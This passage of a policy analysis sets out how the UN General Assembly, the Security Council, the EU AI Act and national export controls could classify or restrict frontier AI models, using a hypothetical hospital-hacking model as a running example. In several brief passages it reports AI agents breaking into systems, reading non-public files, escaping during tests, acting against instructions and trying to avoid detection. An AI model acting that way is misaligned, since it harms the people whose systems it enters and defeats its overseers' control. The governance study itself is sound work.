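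Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, China and India voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The draft affirms the UN's role, opposes control of AI by a few countries and companies, and calls for wider access for developing countries. It excludes military uses. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said Western governments were using pretexts to delay important decisions, especially on sharing technology. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules.

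The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before real discussion there had begun. Britain objected that the text lacked consensus. Russia responded to the procedural complaints by saying it was not creating duplicate processes. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

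Norway also voted against the draft, although its prime minister had sponsored September's call for an international body on frontier AI. Opposing the draft therefore did not necessarily mean opposing international oversight. Because the text concerned access at least as much as danger, the votes in favour were not votes to restrict frontier systems.

Earlier AI resolutions had much wider support. In 2024 the Assembly adopted one led by the United States and another led by China, both by consensus (Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*). When it appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, only Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*). The percentages in the table exclude abstentions, as Article 18 does.

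| Subject of the vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, late 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | 97% | United Nations |
| AI in nuclear command, late 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | 93% | United Nations |
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 98% | Shorouk News |
| Russian draft in committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 (or 42) | 58% | EconoTimes |

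Of the four drafts, only the Russian one received less than two-thirds of the vote. It did not need two-thirds in committee, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. But a recommendation that treated a frontier system as a danger to international peace would need two-thirds in the full Assembly. If the vote matched the Russian draft's in November, the recommendation would fall 12 votes short.

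### Whether the Assembly should classify

The main argument for the Assembly is that frontier systems can endanger countries that have no control over them. Someone can use a California company's model to attack a hospital in Zambia, but Zambia has no say in whether the company releases it. In the Assembly, Zambia has the same vote as the United States. Guterres made a similar point when he told the Security Council that most states had had little say in the AI technologies that would shape their futures.

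Critics can reply that a vote does not give a country the means to judge a model. A small mission in New York may have one diplomat covering AI along with several other subjects, who would have to rely on evidence from companies or larger states. Whether a model can break into hospital computer systems is also a factual question, and 120 governments are no more likely to answer it correctly than a good laboratory.

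This objection is strong against voting on individual models, but weaker against letting the Assembly define the categories. How much harm should put a model in the highest category depends partly on whose losses count. For instance, a threshold of $1 billion in damage might miss an attack that crippled the health service of a small, poor country. States without AI companies therefore have good reason to want a say in the definition. Experts could then test models against it, if they had access to the models.

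Speed is a more practical concern. The scientific panel took ten months from its creation to produce a preliminary report, far longer than Astra took to go from first warning to release. The Assembly can move faster in an emergency, as it did over Ukraine, but governments could see tanks crossing a border then. Agreeing within five days on what a set of cyber tests meant would be harder. States would not have to keep pace with each release if they agreed on categories in advance, but someone would have to update those categories as capabilities change.

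Division in the General Assembly is less of an obstacle than the November vote suggests. Much of the opposition concerned procedure and Russia's handling of the text, and the earlier votes show that large majorities are possible. But those majorities were easier to get because the resolutions required little of governments. A definition that could lead regulators to keep a popular model off the market would have opponents with more to lose.

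The United States has a more basic complaint, that almost all the votes belong to states that have no frontier developers and would lose little if those developers were restricted. When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel, the US delegate said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. In theory, a majority could set a threshold so low that it caught every leading American model and few others.

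However, states without AI developers also lose something if a useful model becomes unavailable. In the Assembly they have mostly demanded more access to AI, so they might set a threshold too high as easily as too low. They also have no domestic AI company to protect, which is an advantage in a body that defines risk. None of this would reassure a US government that rejects any international authority over AI. The Assembly cannot compel that government to accept a category, so the definition would have to be good enough for regulators to adopt voluntarily, either in the US or in markets that American companies want to enter.

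## What the UN Security Council can order

The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can give governments binding orders. It could in principle order the United States to stop the release of the hospital-hacking model, but the United States could veto that order. The Council's powers therefore matter mostly when all five permanent members want the same thing, such as keeping a stolen model away from terrorists.

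### From a finding to an order

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then recommend a response or decide on measures that states must take.

Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, which stop a situation from getting worse without settling who is in the right. In 1987 the Council used Articles 39 and 40 to demand a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq. In the hospital example, it might call on the host state to delay the release for 30 days while a second team repeats the tests. A delay would suit uncertain evidence better than a ban. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council needs an Article 39 finding before it can use Article 40.

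Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures that don't involve armed force. The article's examples include cutting trade, transport and communications, but the Council can choose others. It has used the article to impose arms embargoes, freeze assets and set up a war crimes tribunal. The Council could require states to keep an AI model out of their data centres, stop selling chips to its developer or block online access to the model.

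If such measures fail, or the Council thinks they would, Article 42 permits armed force. The UN has no army, so the Council authorises willing states to act. In 1990 it let navies stop ships to enforce an embargo on Iraq. It could also let states search cargoes at sea for chips bound for an embargoed developer, although advanced chips mostly travel by air. The Council would almost certainly not authorise an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state.

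Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but much of a typical resolution is not a decision. The word "decides" normally creates a duty, while "urges" and "calls upon" often do not. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that whether a resolution is binding must be determined from its wording, the debate that led to it and the Charter articles it invokes. A resolution that only urged governments to test frontier systems would have no more legal force than one from the General Assembly.

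Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. In 1992 Libya argued that an aviation treaty entitled it to try two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing itself. The Security Council had ordered Libya to surrender them, and the International Court of Justice declined to protect the right Libya claimed while the case continued. If the Council embargoed an AI model, a state would have to keep it out even if it had promised in a trade agreement to admit foreign software.

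The duty falls on states, so it reaches a company only through national law. A 1945 US statute lets the president carry out Article 41 measures by restricting Americans' dealings with foreign countries and their nationals. The president could use it to cut off foreign customers' access to the hospital-hacking model, but stopping sales within the US would probably require another law.

Any UN member can bring a dispute or dangerous situation to the Council. Under Article 99, the Secretary-General can also raise any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace, and the Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting. Guterres used the article over Gaza in December 2023, and the United States vetoed the resulting draft resolution two days later. Several Council presidents have chosen to put AI on the agenda, so Article 99 has not been needed. But a Secretary-General who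 learned of a dangerous model could use the article to force a discussion, supported by a brief from the scientific panel. The panel has already published a brief on AI agents that act against their instructions, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

### Whether a frontier system can be a threat to the peace

The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". In 1995 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that the Council has wide discretion but must respect the UN's purposes and principles. Three resolutions show how far the Council has extended the term beyond wars between states.

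The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The resolution treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to peace. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. Earlier sanctions had targeted particular countries and groups, whereas these duties applied everywhere and had no end date. The Council also created a committee of all its members and called on states to report to the committee within 90 days.

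An AI resolution similar to Resolution 1373 could require each state to make it a crime to give a terrorist group the weights of a dangerous model or the computing power to run it. States might also have to help trace stolen copies. But Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, and some governments used their own broad definitions against political opponents. If an AI resolution left "dangerous model" undefined, a government could use it to ban a translation tool popular with dissidents, so the Council would need to define the term before voting.

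In Resolution 1540 of April 2004, the Security Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatened peace, and it acted without waiting for a terrorist group to use one. It ordered states to secure related materials, control exports, and outlaw attempts by non-state groups to make or acquire these weapons. Related materials include technology on national control lists that could be used to design such a weapon. If a government put a biological design model on its list, the resolution would arguably already require it to control that model.

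A Security Council resolution on AI, modelled on Resolution 1540, could order every state to make developers protect the weights of their most capable models, test them for help with biological weapons, and report thefts. Each government would write its own law, as under Resolution 1540, which requires "appropriate effective" measures but does not prescribe their wording. Leaving the wording to governments makes agreement easier but the results uneven. Nearly all states have reported on their weapons laws at least once, but the committee that reads the reports cannot punish a state that does little, and many poorer states lack the staff to enforce their laws.

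In Resolution 2177 of September 2014, the Council found that the scale of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace. It feared unrest in countries still recovering from civil war. More than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution, which did not invoke Chapter VII or impose binding measures. It called on governments to lift travel restrictions and send doctors, laboratories and equipment. If AI agents were spreading through hospital networks in several countries, the Council could use a similar resolution to ask states for technicians and technical data, and to ask software companies for repairs. Such a resolution would probably attract wide support because it would impose no obligations.

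The Council called the Ebola outbreak a threat without having to attribute it to a government. This answers a common doubt about whether it could do the same for AI. *Aware but Unwired* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and conduct it can attribute to them, and that the meaning of Article 39 for AI is underdeveloped. Attribution matters more at the next step, when the Council decides whom to restrain.

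The Council could follow the Ebola case after a large AI incident, or Resolution 1540 if a model gave terrorists real help with biological weapons. France made the second kind of argument in September 2026, when it told the Council that AI was giving more people access to expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The precedents give less support to a finding about a highly capable model that has harmed nobody and that its developer guards well. Resolution 1540 concerned weapons that treaties already banned or restricted, whereas a frontier model is a commercial product with many lawful uses, and no treaty defines when it becomes too dangerous to sell.

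The Council has no close precedent for loss of human control over AI. A European diplomat quoted anonymously in The Standard said that it fell squarely within the Council's mandate, and asked whether interacting algorithms might one day start a war. A war would plainly fall within that mandate, but the Council would want to act before one began, and would then need evidence that the danger was more than a laboratory result.

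### The objection that the Council is not a legislature

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 placed general duties on every state with no time limit, much as a statute does. Critics say that the Charter gave the Council emergency powers over particular crises and left general rules to treaties, which bind only the states that accept them. During the talks on Resolution 1540, Pakistan objected that an unrepresentative Council should not legislate for the world. India, which has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, feared that the Council would impose duties from treaties India had refused to sign.

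Defenders reply that Article 39 lets the Council act against any threat to the peace, and that Article 41 does not limit its measures to one country or a short period. States also accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN. Their later behaviour supports this reading. Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540, most governments reported on how they carried it out, and in 2014 the Council unanimously ordered states to criminalise travel for terrorist purposes.

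Speed is another argument for the Council. Resolution 1373 took much of its content from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified by September 2001. The Council made those rules binding on all UN member states less than three weeks after the 11 September attacks. An AI treaty could be ratified just as slowly, while the systems it covered changed every few months.

After 25 years of practice, the defenders have the better legal case, but the objection about fairness is harder to answer, especially for AI. Fifteen governments would be writing rules for 193, and the five with vetoes include the two with the leading developers. Permanent duties would also be hard to repeal, because a single veto can keep them in place. The Council could reduce these problems by consulting all UN members, as it did in an open debate before adopting Resolution 1540, and by giving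 an AI resolution an end date. It could also use categories that the General Assembly had already approved.

### The veto and the home states of AI developers

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes out of 15 for any Council decision. Nine votes are enough on procedural questions, such as whether to put AI on the agenda. A substantive decision, including an Article 39 finding or an order under Article 41, fails if a permanent member votes against it. An abstention is not a veto, so the United States could let an AI resolution pass without endorsing it.

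A party to a dispute must abstain from some Council votes, mainly those under Chapter VI, which lets the Council recommend peaceful ways to settle disputes. The rule does not apply to Chapter VII. If the hospital-hacking model had broken into Finnish hospitals and Finland complained to the Council, the United States should arguably abstain from a vote on recommending talks between the two governments, although members have rarely observed the abstention rule. The United States could still veto a Chapter VII order to halt the model's release.

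China could protect its own developers in the same way. Britain and France also have AI companies, and permanent members often use the veto to protect their allies. A binding order against a particular company would therefore be plausible only if no permanent member would protect the company's home country, and most frontier developers are based in countries with that protection. Orders against criminals and terrorists would be easier to pass, since neither the United States nor China gains if such groups obtain a dangerous model.

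A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 might suit the American preference for national rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September 2026 that each country's representatives should regulate AI for their own people, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. Such a resolution could require every state to have laws against the theft and terrorist use of frontier models but leave the content of those laws to national parliaments. The United States proposed Resolution 1540, but its present government might see a binding duty to legislate as the global governance that Kratsios rejects.

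### The Council's meetings on AI

Four formal meetings of the Council have dealt mainly with AI, and a fifth dealt with technology and conflict more broadly. Britain convened the first in July 2023. At that meeting, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States convened the second in December 2024. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) also records informal meetings of Council members, including one on AI and hate speech that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023.

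South Korea's president chaired the third formal meeting, on 24 September 2025. Speaking for Britain, Lammy said in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that diplomats, peacebuilders and terrorists all now had superhuman expertise on their phones. According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistan's defence minister said that the conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another.

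On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security, speaking only for themselves. France was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. They recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and promised to keep following the subject, but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

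None of the five formal meetings appears to have produced a resolution or a presidential statement. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all 15 members and does not normally bind anyone. The Council adopted one in October 2024, but it covered scientific developments in general. Members were due to adopt another, on terrorism, in September 2026 after reportedly tense talks over its references to technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). A text on terrorists' use of AI and drones would not classify frontier systems or restrict their developers.

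### What the Council heard on 23 September 2026

France called the fourth meeting to discuss the safety of frontier systems, including the loss of human control, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and read non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

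Bengio asked for the most far-reaching control. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license nuclear power. He warned of catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control, and wanted international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents had recently done things that would be crimes if a person had done them, and had tried to avoid detection.

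AI companies say competition forces them to keep building more powerful systems. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bengio's reply that the race results from the companies' own choices and that they could slow down. One company may well be able to slow down, but it cannot make its competitors follow. Licensing would address this by holding all of them to the same conditions, at least in the countries that adopted it. The Council has no office that could issue licences, so it would have to order states to create their own licensing systems.

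Besides narrow agreements, Amodei asked for common worldwide tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system to notify states of AI incidents that matter to global security. Xinhua reports that he also wanted states to be able to assess frontier systems and verify each other's commitments. His proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would fit most easily into a Council resolution, because Resolution 1540 already requires states to legally prohibit non-state groups from making such weapons. Verification would be much harder to order, since it would probably require a host state to let foreigners examine its companies' most valuable models.

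Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and safely control them. He did not want AI laboratories to make the most important decisions alone. He proposed common measurements, incident reports, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of new threats. His test for building a system puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it would restrain a company only if someone else judged the evidence. Three weeks before Altman's statement, OpenAI had released Astra after judging the evidence itself.

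Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to publish complete records of what their agents did, possibly as a legal requirement. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools refused more requests. A Council order that removed capable models from the market without an exception for defenders could leave hospitals and banks less protected against attackers who already had copies of the models.

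The United States answered that international dialogue must not turn into global governance. Kratsios said that governments cannot govern technology they do not understand, and that the Council should help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. He saw no reason to pause development. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he cited American work with AI companies on testing and with others on fixing security flaws. He has a point about expertise, but the countries that lack it would also gain most from shared evidence, and American testing does not entitle them to see the results.

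China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also attacked major powers that sought "digital hegemony" by monopolising technology, and said that large technology companies should be subject to legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He was more open to international rules than the United States was, but in these remarks he did not offer to let the Council restrict Chinese developers.

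Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. Both governments were more open to common rules than the United States. The United States and China were meanwhile discussing their own channel for serious AI incidents.

### The debate of 24 November 2026

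Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired the fifth meeting, an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Much of the debate concerned war, and Guterres repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, a week after about 100 countries had failed to start negotiations in Geneva. Speakers also saw benefits in AI for early warning and peacekeeping, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026).

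Fu asked states to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology, but warned them against overstretching the idea of national security or putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China could use the same argument against an Article 39 finding that led to restrictions on chips or models. It may prefer to discuss AI in the General Assembly, where developing countries have most of the votes and resolutions could not stop a Chinese company from releasing a model.

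The Council has taken a small step to address its lack of expertise. Its members' new informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). In September the Center on International Cooperation had listed the lack of regular technical advice first among the Council's practical gaps. It also judged that the permanent members agreed too little to create a formal subsidiary body for AI. An informal group needs less agreement, but it cannot require a developer to hand over test results.

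## How the European Union designates and restricts AI models

The European Commission can require a developer to hand over its test results, which the Security Council's expert group cannot do. It can also tell the developer to withdraw a model from sale in the EU's 27 countries. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives the Commission both powers, and it has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the arrangement a hybrid because the Commission shares enforcement with the member states. National authorities supervise most AI products, but the Commission alone supervises the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

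### The systemic-risk category

The Act has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Developers must consider chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

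Under Article 51 of the Act, which the Commission publishes online with the July 2026 amendments, a model belongs in the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission can also designate a model because its capabilities or effects are equivalent.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the first condition, or after it learns that the model will. A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have to report the model before it exists. The company can argue that its model is an exception, but it must prove this, and the model stays in the category if the Commission is not convinced.

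Designation is useful for models that the compute threshold misses. *Annex XIII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria, which include a model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and reach. For reach, the law presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

Unlike OpenAI's scale, the category has no grades. A model that barely passes the compute threshold has the same legal status as one that can break into a hardened web browser. The developer of either must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents, but may go on selling it. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Act falls short of the licensing Bengio wanted. A broad category with moderate consequences is easier to apply, but it lets the Commission put off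 the hardest judgement, how much danger is too much, until it considers a restriction.

### One model, from alert to restriction

Suppose the hospital-hacking model comes from a Californian company, which trained it on the answers of a stronger model. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate of its training compute is 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold. The company sells access in Europe and has not notified the Commission.

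According to the European Commission, the EU's scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's, has 60 independent experts. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, dates their appointment to 1 June 2026. Under the panel's rules, which SpringLex (2025) reproduces, members should be independent of every AI provider, which is stricter than the UN panel's rule.

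Under Article 90, the experts may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category, and they must set out the facts and their reasoning. Suspicion is a low threshold, which suits experts who have seen only an outside tester's report. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. If the experts need more evidence, they can ask the Commission under Article 91 to obtain it from the company.

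If it acts, it informs the AI Board, in which every member state has a representative, and asks the company to provide its test records by a deadline. If the records confirm, for example, that the model can attack hospital networks without human help, the Commission designates the model, and the AI Office, after consulting the Board, starts an evaluation under Article 92.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the Commission's procedural rules, allows the examiners to obtain the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company must remove technical constraints that would seriously impede the evaluation, so it could not offer only a version designed to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the examiners tried. Outside experts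 must keep what they learn secret and secure, and the Commission checks whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It also allows the Commission to request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model "where necessary and appropriate". The article requires an evaluation for safeguards but not for withdrawal, which is the harsher measure. A court would probably still expect strong evidence before a withdrawal, because EU measures have to be proportionate. Although the article calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a company that refuses.

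The case may end before that. If the company offers during talks to sell the model only to vetted security firms, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that no further action is needed.

| Step | Who acts | Part played by member states |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the compute threshold | Commission | Their ministers in the Council of the EU can block it, as can the European Parliament |
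| Qualified alert | Scientific panel | None |
| Information request | Commission | Board informed |
| Designation | Commission | None |
| Evaluation | AI Office | Board consulted |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commission | Board informed |
| Fine | Commission | Board informed as appropriate |
| Court review | Court of Justice of the EU | Any government can bring a case |

No step from the alert to the fine requires a vote by the member states. They voted when they adopted the Act, and a committee of their representatives later approved the procedural rules of July 2026. France therefore could not veto the withdrawal of a French model, but it could challenge the decision in court.

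The full sequence could take months, during which the company could keep selling the model. For emergencies, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence that the company broke the Act. In the hospital example, the missing notification might be enough evidence of a breach. A company that had followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model would be harder to stop this way. A developer might also argue that the Commission gave itself this power, because it appears in the procedural rules and not in Article 93.

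### Fines and the courts

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days and 50 pages to reply. A fine would therefore usually come too late to prevent a launch as quick as Astra's, but the Commission can request a restriction without waiting for the fine procedure.

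The Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out. It can cancel, reduce or increase fines. For other decisions, EU courts normally check whether the Commission broke the law or made an obvious error, and leave complex technical judgements to it. Bringing a case does not suspend a model's withdrawal, so the company would have to ask the judges separately to let it keep selling the model.

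The Act is less precise about how a company can get a restriction lifted. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, but Article 93 sets no timetable for reviewing a withdrawal. If the Californian company fixed its model within a month, the article would not require the Commission to decide by any particular date whether the model could return to the market.

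### The record since August 2026

The developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office talked with developers about how they were complying. The Commission said it would keep using such talks first and turn to its formal powers where talks were not enough. On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' break-ins before the incidents became public.

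The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it demanded that leading developers provide information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said the questions covered how companies monitor models after release and use outside testers. She described outside testing of very capable models as a legal duty.

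In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what developers told it (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

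ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that, according to Virkkunen, the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report incidents does little to reveal those a company has not noticed, which makes the Commission's own testing more important.

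Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the Commission's work an investigation, but in November Virkkunen was still speaking of investigations as a possible next step. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have designated a model on its own initiative, ordered a restriction, opened formal proceedings or fined anyone under these powers. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But legislators imposed that ban on a whole type of system, without any finding about a particular model.

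Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act regulates models on the EU market and excludes those that companies use only for research and development before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The agents escaped during tests, so a company could argue that an unreleased model was outside the law. The Commission could reply that a model already on sale remains covered while its maker tests it. For unreleased models, it could point out that the duty to notify may begin before release. This argument is weaker, because a duty to report a forthcoming model does not obviously cover every accident during its development.

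The slow start is not surprising given the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Since 2023 it has made preliminary findings against companies in 20 cases but has fined only three firms, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It responds that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. It recently closed one case after Meta promised changes to Facebook and Instagram, much as Article 93 allows for AI models. That pace may be acceptable in a case about a shopping site, but a frontier model could be obsolete before its case ended.

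### What a world body could copy

A world body could copy the Act's procedure more easily than the EU's power to enforce it. Governments could agree on categories and procedures in a treaty, let independent experts raise alerts, and let an executive decide each case without a government vote. They could also promise to pass national laws giving inspectors as much access as the Commission's examiners have.

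The Commission's strength comes from a market of about 450 million people, rules that bind companies directly, and courts whose judgments member states normally obey. A UN agency has no market, so it would depend on its members to close their markets, as some proposed treaties would require.

Even the Commission's market power has a limited effect on the danger in the hospital example. If the company withdrew its model from Europe, a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital, and the hospital's own security staff would lose access to it. Europeans would be safer if the company changed the model everywhere to keep its European customers. This is plausible if separate versions are expensive, but safeguards are often software that a company can apply to European accounts alone.

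The same consent would also be hard to get outside the EU. EU governments were used to giving the Commission power over companies, for example in competition cases, and most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Even so, in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect their own AI companies. The United States and China have much more at stake, so they would be less likely to give up a vote on individual restrictions.

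The Commission also cannot stop a company from training a model in California or using it there. Within Europe, the Act does not cover AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore keep using a military version of a model that the Commission had withdrawn from civilian sale.

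## Restrictions imposed by single states and groups of states

The United States can stop a Californian company from offering a model anywhere in the world, which the European Commission cannot do. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers. Most other governments have less direct ways to restrict a frontier system. Some control the chips, machines or data centres that developers need, and they can do more by acting together.

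### Developers, chips and data centres

A host state has the most control because its regulators and courts have jurisdiction over the people who hold a model's weights. It can intervene before a release, or even before training, if its law allows this.

A state without leading AI developers may still control something those developers need. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, although it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, so a Taiwanese manufacturer has to follow them. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced export controls on chipmaking equipment that broadly matched American aims. Each government acted under its own law,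 without a treaty, and China, the main target, had no part in the decisions.

Chip controls work slowly. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands cut off the supply of new chips to the developer of the hospital-hacking model, the developer could still run the finished model on chips it already had. An order to data centres would work faster. If the model ran in California, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, Norway could order its operators to switch it off within a day, but the developer would move the work to California and the Emirates. If all three governments gave the same order, the developer would have to find data centres somewhere else.

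### The June 2026 directive

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to block all foreign nationals from using the model, a few days after its public release. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a limited group of users. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

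The order came as a surprise. The administration had earlier signalled, including in an executive order, that it would not set up a licensing regime for AI models, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic спря достъпа до водещи АІ модели заради забрана за чуждестранна употреба*, which relayed a Bloomberg report.

Anthropic said the government had cited national security authorities, but did not name a statute. The Commerce Department normally controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology leave the country. It can impose this requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a rule, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022. The department also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This "deemed export" rule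 may explain how an export order could apply to an engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

Export law less clearly covers a model that people use over the internet. Fable 5's customers receive its answers, not its weights, and the department had advised cloud companies years earlier that selling foreigners the use of remote computers was not in itself an export. Anthropic would have had difficulty arguing this in court, because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the usual judicial review of government agencies. The company would have needed narrower grounds, such as a claim that the order was unconstitutional. Wilful violations can also bring up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would keep a service running during a legal challenge.

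Anthropic switched both models off for Americans too because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A list of customers' passports would not have solved the problem because, as National Law Review explains, many requests reach a model through other companies' software and automated agents. If a Canadian nurse uses an American hospital's scheduling tool, Anthropic may see only a request from the hospital's account.

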